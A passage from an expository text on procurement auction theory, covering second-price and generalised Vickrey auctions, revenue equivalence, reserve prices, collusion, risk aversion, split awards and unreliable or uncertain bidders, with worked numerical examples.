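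The buyer pays 35 under the GVA, compared with 29 in the separate auctions. But it could not count on paying 29, because that price depends on A taking on a second job at a loss. An agent that foresaw this danger would bid differently. Holding the auctions one after the other would let A bid 20 for task 2 after winning task 1, but the agents would again have to study their rivals before bidding in the first auction. If B knew A's costs, it would see that losing task 1 would let it win task 2 at a profit of 6, so it should bid 21 for task 1, although its cost is 15.

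The GVA removes this guesswork but requires more information. An agent must declare a cost for every combination of tasks, which means three costs for two tasks and 1,023 for ten. Some agents may be unable to put a figure on even one combination. Landolt and colleagues consider households that an electricity grid might pay to run their heating or washing machines at different times. A household may know which of two schedules it prefers without knowing what either is worth in money.

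Their method asks each household to compare pairs of options, estimates its costs from the answers, and applies the GVA to the estimates. Because the estimates contain errors, a household may gain a little by lying. They prove that, with high probability, this gain is below a limit that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of comparisons. The proof assumes that costs follow a known form and that honest answers follow a standard statistical model of choice.

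### Is there another efficient and truthful rule?

Under broad conditions, no rule outside the family that Groves described is as truthful and efficient as the GVA while costing the buyer less. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved this in the 1970s, both for participants who might have any values for the possible outcomes and for participants who might have any continuous values.

These are strong assumptions, since an organiser usually knows something about which values are plausible. Holmström showed that the result usually still holds when some values are ruled out, even though having fewer lies to guard against might have allowed other payment rules. It holds if the possible values are smoothly connected, which roughly means that any participant's values can change gradually into any other possible values without passing through impossible ones. A set is smoothly connected if it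 contains every weighted average of its members, as does the set of all costs between 0 and 100.

For a single task, the reason is much like the one that ruled out the first-price and third-price rules. Let m be the cost below which it is efficient for the agent to do the task, given its rivals' bids. If the agent's cost can be arbitrarily close to m on either side, bidding that cost is always optimal only if the agent receives exactly m more for doing the task than for not doing it.

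This fixes the difference between winning and losing but not the amount a loser receives. If losers receive nothing, the winner receives m, as in the second-price auction. Ausubel and Milgrom prove the corresponding result for sales of several goods in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*. The GVA is the only efficient and truthful rule under which losers neither pay nor receive money, provided the possible values are smoothly connected and include that of a bidder who wants nothing.

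The buyer can sometimes pay less than the second-lowest bid if there are gaps between the possible costs. Suppose the buyer knows that A's cost is either 40 or 60, and B has bid 55. A should get the task only if its cost is 40. A gains nothing by lying if the payment is anywhere from 40 to 60, so the buyer could pay 40 instead of 55. *Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design* (2025) uses a generalisation of Groves's payments to derive the efficient mechanism that raises the most revenue when participants' possible values have gaps.

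Smoothness can also matter. Holmström gives an example in which it fails at only one point for each possible decision, yet a rule outside Groves's family is also truthful and efficient. Carbajal (2010), in *On the uniqueness of Groves mechanisms and the payoff equivalence principle*, later found a weaker condition that covers some non-smooth cases and is necessary and sufficient under regular assumptions. Still, a buyer that knows only a range for each agent's cost must pay the second price unless it gives up efficiency, truthfulness or the rule that losers receive nothing.

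### Tasks that are worth more together

If the value of several tasks to the buyer is the sum of their separate values, and each agent's costs also add up this way, the generalised Vickrey auction is equivalent to a separate second-price auction for each task. The buyer then never pays more than the tasks are worth to it, but it can overpay when it needs a combination of tasks.

Suppose a buyer values a completed pair of tasks at 3 and either task alone at nothing. Each task has only one possible supplier, whose cost is zero. Each supplier's participation raises the total value to the others from zero to 3, so the GVA pays each supplier 3. The buyer pays 6 for something worth 3 because both payments are based on the same gain of 3.

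Porter and colleagues use a similar example to prove that no mechanism can guarantee all four goals in such cases. The pair is again worth 3, but each supplier's cost may be either 0 or 2.

Suppose one supplier's cost is 2 and the other's is 0. Completing the pair is efficient because it produces a gain of 1, so the supplier with a cost of 2 must receive at least 2. Now suppose both costs are 0. Either supplier could claim a cost of 2 and collect at least 2, so each must receive at least 2 for reporting honestly. The buyer therefore pays at least 4 and loses at least 1. Porter and colleagues extend the result to any larger number of agents and tasks.

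The theorem rules out a guarantee, but the buyer does not always lose money. Suppose each task in the first example also had a second possible supplier with a cost of 1. Losing one of the original suppliers would reduce the others' total by only 1, so each would receive 1. The buyer would pay 2 and gain 1. Competition for each task protects the buyer, even though either task alone is still useless.

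Narahari describes a buyer that needs a route made up of links owned by different suppliers. One route has two links that cost 10 each, and the other has links that cost 5 and 20. Under the GVA, the buyer takes the first route and pays 15 for each link, or 30 in all. If the link that costs 20 cost 95 instead, the buyer would pay 90 for each link on the first route, or 180 in all, although the second route would cost its suppliers only 100.

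Adding a supplier can also raise the price. Suppose the second route's links cost 5 and 15, so that both routes cost 20 and the buyer pays 20. A new supplier then offers a connecting link for 2 that lets the buyer combine the cheaper first link with the second link of the other route. The best route now costs 17, which is 3 less than before. Removing any one of its three links would raise the cost of the route back to 20, so each supplier receives its own cost plus 3, and the buyer pays 26 in total. In a second-price auction for one task, by contrast, another honest bidder can only lower the price or leave it unchanged.

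### False identities and colluding losers

In the example of the pair worth 3, a supplier might also profit from pretending to be two suppliers. If one firm could do both tasks at no cost, the GVA would pay it 3. If it registered each half of its business under a different name, it would receive 6. Two firms would also lose 3 by merging, even if they could work more efficiently together.

This trick doesn't work with a single task. A second bid from the same agent either has no effect or lowers the price that the agent's other identity receives.

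Ausubel and Milgrom show that even losing bidders may be able to exploit the GVA when several items are for sale. In their example, one bidder would pay $2 billion for two spectrum licences together but nothing for one alone. Two others each value a single licence at $0.5 billion. If everyone bids honestly, the first bidder wins both licences. But if the other two each bid $2 billion for one licence, each wins one and pays nothing, because the remaining bidders' total declared value would be $2 billion with or without it.

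A buyer of tasks faces the same danger. Suppose it needs two tasks done. Firm D will do only both together, for 20, while firms E and F can each do one of the tasks for 15. If all three are honest, D gets both tasks and receives 30. If E and F both declare costs of zero, they get one task each. If either were absent, the buyer would have to use D at a cost of 20, so each receives 20 and gains 5. The buyer pays 40 instead of 30, and the true cost of the work rises from 20 to 30.

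E and F must trust each other for this to work. If E declared zero but F declared its true cost of 15, they would still win, but E would receive only 5 and lose 10. F would receive 20 whether or not it kept its promise to declare zero, so it has no financial incentive either way. A single firm using two names does not have this problem. Ausubel and Milgrom credit Sakurai, Yokoo and Matsubara with the first studies of such false-name bidding.

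The scheme depends on D's refusal to do one task alone. If D offered to do either task separately for 10, the buyer could replace E with D and keep F. E and F would then each receive only 10 for work that costs them 15. Ausubel and Milgrom prove more generally that, in sales, collusion by losers and the use of false identities cannot be profitable if all bidders regard the goods as substitutes, meaning that a higher price for one good never reduces their demand for another. If even one bidder does not, both strategies are profitable for some possible values of the other bidders. Agents can also collude over a single task, but only if the winner takes part.

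### When the buyer's value is private

The derivation of the second-price rule assumed that V was known. If only the buyer knows V, the buyer may have a reason to understate it. A buyer that expected A to bid 40 could claim that the task was worth 41, and A would then receive 41 instead of 55. But if A's cost was actually 45, the task would go undone even though it was worth 100.

The GVA can give the buyer a reason to be honest by treating it like any other participant. If the task goes to A, the total for everyone except the buyer is −40, because A's work costs 40. Without the buyer there would be no task and the total would be zero. The buyer therefore receives −40 − 0, so it pays 40.

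A still receives 55, so someone else must provide the other 15. The buyer gains 60 and A gains 15, a total of 75, but the task creates a gain of only 60. Each participant receives its full contribution to the total gain, and these contributions overlap because the task needs both a buyer and an agent. The shortfall would be larger with less competition. If A were the only agent, it would receive 100 while the buyer still paid 40, and the shortfall of 60 would equal the whole gain from the task.

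Vickrey had found the same problem in 1961. His article begins with a scheme in which a state marketing agency would buy a product from several sellers and supply it to several purchasers. To make honesty profitable, the agency would pay sellers more than the competitive price and charge purchasers less. Vickrey called the resulting loss the scheme's basic drawback and doubted that the benefits could justify it, because raising public money has its own costs. Every cheaper version he considered either required outside information about the right price or gave traders a reason to lie again.

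The uniqueness theorem helps explain why he could not find a way to avoid the deficit. Green and Laffont proved that if participants may have any values, no truthful and efficient mechanism can also make the payments balance. The imbalance may be a surplus, as with Clarke's lamp, or a deficit, as here. Guo, Markakis and colleagues (2013) describe the more modest aim of minimising what participants must pay while keeping the mechanism truthful and efficient and avoiding a deficit.

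The size and direction of the imbalance also depend on how a participant's absence is defined. MacKie-Mason and Varian give an example with one buyer and one seller in which there is no deficit, because they treat the seller's item as available to the buyer even when the seller is absent. If the seller values the item at 40 and the buyer values it at 100, the buyer pays 40 and the seller receives nothing. The seller would do better by not taking part and keeping the item. In an auction for a task, an absent agent does no work, so its participation is voluntary and the payments must reflect that.

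Narahari shows that payments can balance if one participant's preferences are known, because that participant needs no incentive to be honest and can absorb any surplus or deficit left by the others' payments. In the second-price auction for a single task, the buyer is that participant. Its value of 100 is known, so it pays the full 55 instead of the 40 it would pay if it needed an incentive to report that value honestly.

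## What the buyer pays, and how it could pay less

When A, B and C have costs of 40, 55 and 70, the buyer in a second-price auction pays 55 for work that costs A 40. The gap is smaller when B's cost is closer to A's. A buyer that does not know the costs can compare auctions only by what it would pay on average.

### The average payment

Suppose V is 1 and there are n agents. Each agent's cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The n costs divide the interval into n + 1 gaps with the same average length, so the lowest cost averages 1/(n + 1) and the second-lowest averages 2/(n + 1). In a second-price auction, the buyer therefore pays 2/(n + 1) on average. The formula also works for a single agent, which receives the reserve price of 1.

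| Agents | Average lowest cost | Average payment | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 |
| 9 | 1/10 | 1/5 | 4/5 |

The average payment here is always twice the average lowest cost, but only because the range of costs starts at zero. If four agents had costs between 50 and 100, the lowest cost would average 60 and the payment would average 70.

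### Why a first-price auction costs the same

The same model shows the margin agents add in a first-price auction. Suppose there are two agents, A and B, and B always bids halfway between its cost and 1. If A has cost c and bids b, it wins with probability 2(1 − b), so its expected gain is 2(1 − b)(b − c). This is largest when b is halfway between c and 1. So if each agent expects the other to bid this way, neither can do better by bidding differently.

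With n agents, the equilibrium bid is

b(c) = (1 + (n − 1)c)/n = c + (1 − c)/n.

To check this, let an agent with cost c bid as if its cost were x. It wins if all its rivals have costs above x, so its expected gain is

(x + (1 − x)/n − c)(1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹.

The derivative with respect to x is (n − 1)(1 − x)ⁿ⁻²(c − x), which is positive when x is below c and negative when x is above c. So the agent does best by choosing x = c. Vickrey gave the equivalent formula for a sale and showed that the equilibrium is unique.

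If an agent with cost c has the lowest cost, its rivals' costs are spread evenly between c and 1, and the lowest of them averages c + (1 − c)/n. With its margin included, a first-price winner therefore asks for exactly what it would expect to receive in a second-price auction. The lowest cost averages 1/(n + 1), so the payment again averages 2/(n + 1).

The two payments usually differ in any one auction. If the agents believe that costs are spread evenly between 0 and 100, A, whose cost is 40, bids 60 in a first-price auction against two rivals. The buyer then pays 60, instead of the 55 it would pay in a second-price auction. If B's cost were 65, the buyer would still pay 60 in the first-price auction but would pay 65 in the second-price auction.

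Vickrey calculated that with n agents, the variance of the second-price payment is 2n/(n − 1) times that of the first-price payment, so it is four times as large with two agents. A buyer that dislikes uncertainty would therefore prefer the first-price auction, even though the average payment is the same.

### Revenue equivalence

The two averages match for many other distributions of costs too. Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, and Riley and Samuelson, in *Optimal Auctions*, independently proved general versions of this result, known as the revenue equivalence theorem. For a buyer of tasks, it says that every auction leads to the same average payment if the task always goes to the lowest-cost agent and an agent with the highest possible cost expects no profit. The theorem assumes that

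- the agents' costs are independent, so that one agent's cost reveals nothing about another's;
- the agents are symmetric, meaning that their costs come from the same continuous distribution;
- the agents are neutral to risk.

Klemperer (1999), in *Auction Theory*, gives a short proof. Let S(c) be the expected profit of an agent with cost c, and P(c) its chance of getting the task. An agent whose cost is lower by a small amount d could copy this agent's bid. It would receive the same payments and win as often, but would save d whenever it did the work. Its expected profit must therefore be at least d × P(c) higher. The same comparison in the other direction shows that it cannot be much higher than that. As d shrinks, the two limits meet, so profit falls at the rate P(c) as cost rises. If the highest possible cost is 1, then

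S(c) = S(1) + ∫ P(x) dx, integrated from c to 1.

The payment rule does not appear in this equation, so two auctions with the same P and S(1) give each agent the same expected profit. The buyer's payments must cover that profit plus the cost of the work. To pay less on average, the buyer has to change how often agents with different costs get the task.

### A reserve price below the task's value

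The buyer could pay less by setting the reserve price below V, but it would then sometimes refuse an agent that could do the task for less than the task is worth. With V equal to 1 and two agents, the best reserve price is 1/2.

| Agents with costs below 1/2 | Probability | What the lower reserve price changes | Average effect on the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1/4 | Nothing | 0 |
| One | 1/2 | The buyer pays 1/2 instead of an average of 3/4 | +1/8 |
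| Neither | 1/4 | The buyer forgoes an average gain of 1/6 | −1/24 |

The buyer's expected gain rises 25 per cent, from 1/3 to 5/12, while the agents' combined profit falls from 1/3 to 1/6. The total gain falls from 2/3 to 7/12 because a task worth doing goes undone a quarter of the time.

The best reserve price is 1/2. A single agent accepts a price r with probability r, and the buyer then gains 1 − r, so the buyer's expected gain is r(1 − r), which is largest at r = 1/2. With more agents, a small change in the reserve price matters only if all but one of them have costs above it. The buyer then faces the same choice as with a single agent, because the others' costs give no information about the remaining agent's cost. Riley and Samuelson showed that the best reserve price is therefore the same for any number of agents. With n agents, the chance that nobody does the task is (1/2)ⁿ, which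 is less than one in a thousand for ten agents.

For other distributions, let F(r) be the chance that an agent's cost is at most r, and f(r) the rate at which this chance rises with r. The best reserve price satisfies

r + F(r)/f(r) = V.

The left side is what it costs the buyer to make acceptance slightly more likely. The buyer must pay r to the additional agents who accept and a little more to those who would have accepted anyway. When costs are spread evenly from zero, the left side is 2r, so the best reserve price is V/2. Myerson proved that no other mechanism gives the buyer a higher expected gain if the agents are symmetric, their costs are independent, everyone is risk-neutral and the left side always rises with r. If the left side does not always rise, the best mechanism may assign the task by lottery when costs fall in certain ranges.

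Honest bidding is still a dominant strategy, since the reserve price does not depend on the bids. A buyer that misjudges the distribution of costs may choose a poor reserve price, but this gives agents no reason to lie.

The buyer must also keep to its reserve price. Suppose V is 100, the reserve price is 50 and the lowest cost is 52. After the auction fails, the buyer would like to invite new bids at a higher reserve price. If agents expect this, some of those with costs below 50 will wait for the second round, and Riley and Samuelson show that the buyer's expected gain falls.

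They also show that charging agents to bid can replace the lower reserve price. With two agents and V equal to 1, the right fee is 1/4. An agent with a cost of 1/2 wins only if its rival stays out, which happens half the time, and the buyer then pays it 1. Its expected profit before the fee is therefore 1/4, just enough to cover it, so agents with higher costs stay out. The buyer's expected gain is again 5/12.

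The buyer does worse if it gives one party the right to match another's offer. Riley and Samuelson note that tenants often have this right when their home is for sale. In procurement, an existing contractor might have it. If the buyer accepts no price above 1/2, a rival with a cost below 1/2 should ask for 1/2. Asking for less would raise the rival's chance of winning, because the contractor matches only offers above its own cost, but not by enough to make up for the lost profit. The buyer's expected gain is 3/8, a tenth less than with the best auction, and the contractor sometimes gets the task even though the rival's cost is lower.

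### One more agent

A buyer may gain more by finding another agent than by choosing the best reserve price. With three agents and a reserve price of 1, the buyer's expected gain is 1/2, compared with 5/12 for two agents and the best reserve price. Adding the third agent also raises the total gain from 2/3 to 3/4, whereas lowering the reserve price with two agents reduces it to 7/12.

| Agents | Buyer's gain with a reserve price of 1 | Buyer's gain with a reserve price of 1/2 |
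|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.417 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.531 |
| 4 | 0.600 | 0.613 |

Bulow and Klemperer (1996), in *Auctions Versus Negotiations*, proved that this holds much more generally. An auction with n + 1 symmetric bidders and no special reserve price is better for the organiser than the best mechanism with n bidders, provided the bidders' information is independent and a condition like the one on r + F(r)/f(r) holds. They were mainly interested in company takeovers, but they note that the result also applies to procurement.

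The argument is easy to follow when costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The buyer's expected gain is then the average of 1 − 2c, where c is the cost of whichever agent does the task. With the best reserve price, the buyer assigns the task to the agent for which 1 − 2c is largest. If it is negative for every agent, the buyer assigns the task to nobody and gains zero. Adding an agent instead of a reserve price replaces this zero with another value of 1 − 2c. That value also averages zero, but the buyer uses it only when it is larger than the others, so on average the buyer gains.

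A third agent's value to the buyer depends on how likely its cost is to be below 1. If that probability is p, adding the agent raises the buyer's gain from 1/3 to 1/3 + p/6. This increase is larger than the one from the best reserve price only if p is above one half.

A low reserve price can also discourage agents from entering. Preparing a bid costs money, and an agent may not learn its cost of doing the task until it has spent some. Klemperer explains that in a second-price auction with a reserve price of V, an agent's profit equals what its presence adds to the total gain, so it enters when it expects to add more than its entry cost. If similar agents keep entering until they expect to break even, the buyer receives the entire gain that remains after their entry costs. The buyer then does best by maximising that gain, which it does by setting the reserve price at V.

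### When the agents differ

If the buyer knows that one agent usually has lower costs than another, the best mechanism favors the weaker agent. Suppose V is 100, A's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, and B's anywhere between 40 and 100. In Myerson's mechanism, the buyer compares 2c for A with 2c − 40 for B, where c is each agent's declared cost, so B beats A if its declared cost is less than 20 above A's. The buyer pays the winner the highest cost it could have declared and still won. The mechanism also sets a reserve price of 50 for A and 70 for B.

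If A's cost is 30 and B's is 60, A wins but receives 40, instead of the 60 it would receive in a second-price auction. If A's cost is 45 instead, B wins and receives 65, which is 5 more than the buyer would have paid A, and the total gain is 15 lower because B's cost is 15 higher. The buyer still benefits on average, because it pays A less whenever A wins despite the handicap.

A first-price auction has a similar but less precise effect, because the weaker agent tends to add a smaller margin. This can let the higher-cost agent win, which wastes part of the gain, but it may reduce the buyer's payment. Vickrey worked out one such case in full. In its procurement version, one agent's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, while the other's is a fixed amount k that everyone knows. The second-price payment averages (1 + k²)/2. The first-price auction is cheaper for the buyer if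 k is below about 0.57, and more expensive above that.

If k is 0.2, the buyer pays 0.52 on average in a second-price auction. The agent with the known cost usually wins and receives its rival's cost, which is often high. In a first-price auction, that agent has to ask for less because it does not know how low its rival will bid, and the buyer pays about 0.43 on average. If k is 0.8, the other agent usually wins. It then receives 0.8 in a second-price auction, whereas neither agent bids below 0.81 in the first-price equilibrium. The buyer pays 0.82 on average in the second-price auction and about 0.83 in the first-price auction.

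Vickrey expected that large and obvious differences between bidders would be rare, and that buyers and agents would usually share the benefit of changing to the second-price rule. He also suggested that under this rule, bidders who know more about their rivals would lose their advantage and less informed bidders would gain. He admitted that this was a rash extrapolation from one example. Later work by Eric Maskin and John Riley, which Klemperer summarises, suggests that the first-price auction tends to be better for the buyer when the agents' cost distributions have the same shape but cover different ranges. The second-price auction tends to be better when the distributions cover about the same range but have different shapes. Strong agents prefer the second-price auction and weak agents prefer the first-price auction, so a buyer that needs to attract weaker agents has another reason to choose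 the first-price rule.

### When costs are related

Revenue equivalence also fails if a high cost for one agent makes a high cost for another more likely, even if each agent knows its own cost. In a second-price auction, an agent with a low cost then tends to be paid a low price, which reduces its profit. Klemperer shows that the buyer therefore pays less on average than in a first-price auction, if the agents are symmetric and risk-neutral.

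In theory, the buyer can do better still. Myerson gives an example for a sale, which can be adapted to a buyer who values a task at 110. Each of two agents has a cost of 10 or 100, and each believes there is a two-thirds chance that the other's cost equals its own. The buyer gives the task to an agent with the lowest declared cost and pays only that cost. The buyer also requires any agent that declares 100 to accept a bet, in which the agent pays 30 if its rival declares 10 and receives 15 if its rival declares 100.

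An agent whose cost is 100 breaks even on this bet. An agent with a cost of 10 that declares 100 loses an average of 15 on the bet, because its rival's cost is probably 10 too. This cancels the average profit of 15 from lying, so honesty is an equilibrium, and the buyer keeps the entire gain of 70. But the scheme needs agents that do not mind risk, a buyer that knows the probabilities exactly, and losers that are willing to pay. It also has another equilibrium, in which both agents always declare 100.

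### When the agents fear risk

Cautious agents accept smaller margins in a first-price auction but don't change their second-price bids, so the two auctions no longer cost the buyer the same. Suppose again that two agents have costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that each agent's satisfaction rises with the square root of its profit. The first-price equilibrium bid falls from (1 + c)/2 to (1 + 2c)/3, and the average payment falls from 2/3 to 5/9. The second-price payment stays at 2/3. Riley and Samuelson proved that the buyer always does better with the first-price auction if symmetric agents share the same aversion to risk. The best reserve price in a first-price auction also moves closer to V, because the agents' caution already keeps their bids down.

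Pease and Whitmeyer (2026), in *On Risk Aversion in Auctions*, explain when caution leads agents to bid lower in a first-price auction. A lower bid works like insurance, since the agent accepts less profit if it wins in return for a smaller chance of getting nothing. This requires that winning is never worse than losing. But an agent may not know what a task will cost until it has started, so winning exposes it to risk. A more cautious agent will then ask for more in a second-price auction, because its cost, meaning the least payment it would accept, includes compensation for that risk.

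### Spreading the work over several agents

A buyer that needs similar work again may want to keep several suppliers in business, as well as pay as little as possible for each task. Garimidi, Neuder and Roughgarden (2026), in *Beyond Winner-Take-All Procurement Auctions*, study this problem for blockchains, shared records maintained by many independently run computers. If one supplier always wins, the others may leave. The remaining supplier could then raise its price, neglect to cut its costs, undercut any newcomer or fail.

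Their truthful mechanism divides the work instead of giving it all to one agent. If agent i bids bᵢ for the whole job, its share is

xᵢ = bᵢ^(−α) / Σⱼ bⱼ^(−α).

The buyer chooses the number α. As α approaches zero, the shares become equal, and as α grows, nearly all the work goes to the lowest bidder. With honest bids, these shares minimise Σ cᵢxᵢ^(1+1/α), a version of the total cost that penalises large shares.

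To make honesty a dominant strategy, the buyer pays each agent

pᵢ = bᵢxᵢ + ∫ xᵢ(t) dt, integrated from bᵢ to infinity,

where xᵢ(t) is the share that the agent would have received if it had bid t. The second-price payment follows from the same formula. If an agent receives the whole task for any bid below m and nothing for any bid above it, the payment is b + (m − b) = m.

The following table applies the mechanism to agents with costs of 40, 55 and 70, assuming that each can do a fraction of the job for the same fraction of its cost.

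| Rule | A's share | B's share | C's share | Cost of the work | Buyer's payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 2 | 53.9% | 28.5% | 17.6% | 49.6 | 118.8 |
| α = 5 | 79.1% | 16.1% | 4.8% | 43.9 | 64.5 |
| Second-price auction | 100% | 0% | 0% | 40 | 55 |

When α is 2, the work costs 24 per cent more than the minimum, but the buyer's payment more than doubles and exceeds the task's value of 100. The payment is high because an agent would keep some of the work even if it bid far more. If α is 1 or less, the integral is infinite. Garimidi and colleagues suggest limiting payments by setting a maximum bid and dividing the work among only the few lowest bidders, which spreads the work less widely.

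They prove that when α is at least 1, the work costs at most

1 + (n/α)^(1/α)

times the minimum. With three agents and α equal to 2, this limit is 2.22. The worst case has one cheap agent and several equally expensive ones, and calculating it directly for three agents gives only 1.37. With 100 agents, the limit is 8.1 and the worst case is 5.5, which occurs when one agent has a cost of 1 and the other 99 have costs of 11. The limit is least informative when α is large, because it approaches 2 while the true worst case approaches 1.

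The mechanism also rewards an agent for bidding under several names, because each extra bid brings it another share of the work. Garimidi and colleagues offer two alternatives, but neither makes honest bidding a dominant strategy. In the first, agents pay to compete for a fixed budget, and the buyer divides both the work and the budget in proportion to their payments. An agent gains nothing from using false names, but it can lose money. The second divides the work as described above but pays each agent its own bid for the part it does. An agent that bids at least its cost cannot lose money, and in equilibrium no agent gets more than 1 − 1/α of the work, but agents can again profit from using false names.

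These results cover only the cost of spreading the work in a single auction. Estimating how much the buyer would later save by having more suppliers would require a model of repeated auctions. Some evidence from public procurement suggests that the saving can be substantial. Garimidi and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Nakabayashi, which estimated that 40 per cent fewer small firms would take part if the government stopped reserving contracts for them, and that the loss of competition would significantly raise the government's costs.

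## When the proof's assumptions do not hold

The proof that an agent does best by bidding its true cost assumes that the winner will complete the task, that each agent knows its own cost, that agents do not coordinate their bids, and that the buyer follows the auction's rules. If any of these assumptions fails, an agent that bids honestly may lose money, the wrong agent may win, or the buyer may pay too much.

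### Agents that may fail

Suppose an agent may try to do the task and fail, and only the agent knows its chance of success. The buyer now cares about reliability as well as cost. Porter and colleagues first consider the case where trying costs nothing. If the buyer picks the agent that declares the highest chance of success and pays it a fixed sum on completion, every agent will claim to be certain of success, because exaggerating makes it more likely to get the job and it cannot lose money by taking the job.

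The generalised Vickrey auction does not solve this problem. Suppose the task is worth 100, trying costs nothing, and the two highest declared chances of success are 0.8 and 0.6. The winner appears to raise the buyer's expected gain from 60 to 80, so it receives 20. Had it declared 1, it would have received 40. Unlike in a second-price auction, the winner's declaration affects its payment, because the buyer uses that declaration to estimate the gain.

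Porter and colleagues' solution is to make the payment depend on what actually happens. Their SingleTask mechanism has three steps.

1. Each agent declares its cost and its chance of success.
2. For each agent, the buyer multiplies the declared chance by V and subtracts the declared cost. The agent with the largest result gets the task, provided that the result is positive.
3. Let M be the largest result among the other agents, or zero if none is positive. The winner receives V − M if it completes the task and pays M if it fails.

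In their example, V is 210 and there are three agents.

| Agent | Cost | Chance of success | Expected total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.5 | 75 |
| 2 | 100 | 1.0 | 110 |
| 3 | 60 | 0.9 | 129 |

If all three are honest, agent 3 gets the task and M is 110. Agent 3 receives 100 if it succeeds and pays 110 if it fails. Its expected gain is

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 110 − 60 = 19,

which is also the difference between 129 and 110.

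An ordinary second-price auction would choose agent 1 because it has the lowest cost, and the total gain would average only 75. Paying only on completion would not change the choice. Each agent would still have a dominant strategy, which would be to bid its cost divided by its chance of success: 60 for agent 1, 100 for agent 2 and about 67 for agent 3. The auction would then choose the agent with the lowest cost per success. That would suit a buyer that could keep trying until someone succeeded, but this buyer has only one attempt.

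SingleTask is truthful for the same reason as the second-price auction. An agent with cost c and chance of success p gains pV − c − M on average if it wins, and its declaration does not affect M. It should therefore want to win exactly when pV − c is above M, which is what an honest declaration achieves. If agent 1 claimed to be certain of success, its declared result would rise to 180 and it would win. But M would be 129, so agent 1 would receive 81 on success and pay 129 on failure, losing 54 on average after its cost. If every agent is certain to succeed, the winner receives the ordinary second-price payment.

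The buyer in the example gains 110 whatever happens. If agent 3 succeeds, the buyer pays 100 for something worth 210, and if agent 3 fails, the buyer collects a fine of 110. Agent 3 bears all the risk and ends up either 40 better off or 170 worse off. An honest agent is therefore protected from loss only on average. Porter and colleagues concede that the fines may be undesirable and that they do not know how to reduce the agents' risk. The buyer could add a fixed sum to every agent's payment to cover possible losses, but that sum would be unacceptably large.

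The mechanism also depends on the agents being risk-neutral. Suppose agent 3 is a small firm with savings of 200, and its satisfaction rises with the logarithm of its wealth, so that losing most of its savings would hurt it badly. It would turn down the contract despite the expected profit of 19. Agent 2 would then do the task, reducing the total gain from 129 to 110 and the buyer's gain from 110 to 75.

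By contrast, a firm with no savings may be too willing to take the contract. If the buyer could not collect the fine, agent 1 could claim to be certain of success, receive 81 half the time and make an average profit of 10.5. The buyer would therefore need to take a deposit before work began.

Porter and colleagues show that the fines can be much smaller if the buyer can verify what the agents spend. The buyer reimburses the actual cost and gives each agent a small share of the actual total gain. With a share of 1 per cent, agent 3 would receive a bonus of 1.5 on success and pay 0.6 on failure, and the buyer would expect to keep about 125. But honesty would no longer be a dominant strategy. If agent 1 exaggerated its reliability, agent 3 might do better by exaggerating too, so that the task still went to the best agent. Agent 3 would also have little reason to avoid waste, since spending an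 unnecessary 10 would reduce its bonus by only 0.1.

Zhao, Ramchurn and Jennings (2016), in *Fault Tolerant Mechanism Design for General Task Allocation*, study how widely payments set after the outcome is known can work. In one of their examples, agent 2 gains 1 if a parcel arrives. Agent 2 can deliver the parcel alone with a 0.5 chance of success, or agent 1 can carry it halfway, after which agent 2 is certain to complete the delivery. Agent 1, however, is certain to fail at its half. Under the generalised Vickrey auction, agent 1 could claim to be certain of success and collect 0.5 even though the parcel never arrived. If the payment depended on the outcome, agent 1 would have to pay 0.5 instead.

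Zhao and colleagues prove that this method makes honesty an equilibrium if and only if the participants' valuations are risk-neutral. Honesty is then each participant's best policy whatever the others' costs and chances of success, but this is weaker than a dominant strategy because it assumes the others are honest too.

An agent may be unable to judge its own reliability, in which case the organiser can combine several participants' opinions, such as those of past customers. Honesty remains an equilibrium if and only if the combined estimate is multilinear, meaning it changes at a constant rate with each opinion when the others stay fixed. A weighted average meets this condition, but taking the lowest opinion does not.

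### Costs that depend on what others know

An agent may also be unsure of its cost, and its rivals may have information that would improve its estimate. Suppose a drilling job will cost 100 whoever does it, but nobody knows this. Each agent makes its own estimate, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 80 and 120. The estimates are right on average, but the agent with the lowest one wins. If every agent bids its estimate, the winner tends to lose money once there are more than three agents.

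| Agents | Average winning estimate | Average payment | Winner's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90 | 100 | 0 |
| 4 | 88 | 96 | −4 |
| 9 | 84 | 88 | −12 |
| 19 | 82 | 84 | −16 |

The winning agent tends to be one that underestimated the cost of the task, which economists call the winner's curse. The second-price rule reduces this problem because the winner is paid the second-lowest estimate instead of its own, but with many agents the second-lowest estimate is also too low.

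A careful agent adds a margin to its estimate because winning suggests that the estimate is too low. Its exact bid matters only when it is close to the lowest rival bid. If all agents use the same rule, its estimate is then close to being tied for the lowest. With four agents and no other information about the cost, the true cost averages 10 more than an estimate that ties for the lowest, so in equilibrium each agent adds 10 to its estimate. With nine agents, each adds about 16. The margin therefore grows with the number of agents, whereas in a first-price auction with private costs it shrinks.

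To choose this margin, an agent has to know how many rivals it has, how accurate their estimates are and whether they are making the same correction. The second-price rule therefore no longer lets it bid without studying them. If agents neglect the correction, the buyer may not benefit for long, because a winner that is losing money may abandon the job or demand higher payment. This is one possible source of cost overruns in public works.

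If the agents' costs also differ, one agent may have a reason to mislead the buyer about another's cost. *Complexity of Auctions with Interdependence* (Loiseau, Mauras and Xu, 2026) describes two contractors, Alice and Bob, competing to renovate a country house. Repairing the house would cost Alice 1 if it is in good condition and 100 if it is in poor condition. Bob would rebuild it from scratch at a cost of 10 in either case. Only Bob knows the house's condition.

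With ordinary sealed bids, Alice would have to guess the house's condition. If she thought the two conditions equally likely, she would expect to spend 50.5, so Bob would win even when the house was in good condition. Suppose the buyer instead asks the contractors what they know, works out their costs and applies the second-price rule. If the house is in good condition and Bob says so, Alice gets the job and receives 10. But if Bob falsely says it is in poor condition, Alice's cost appears to be 100, so Bob gets the job, receives 100 and gains 90. The work then costs 10 instead of 1.

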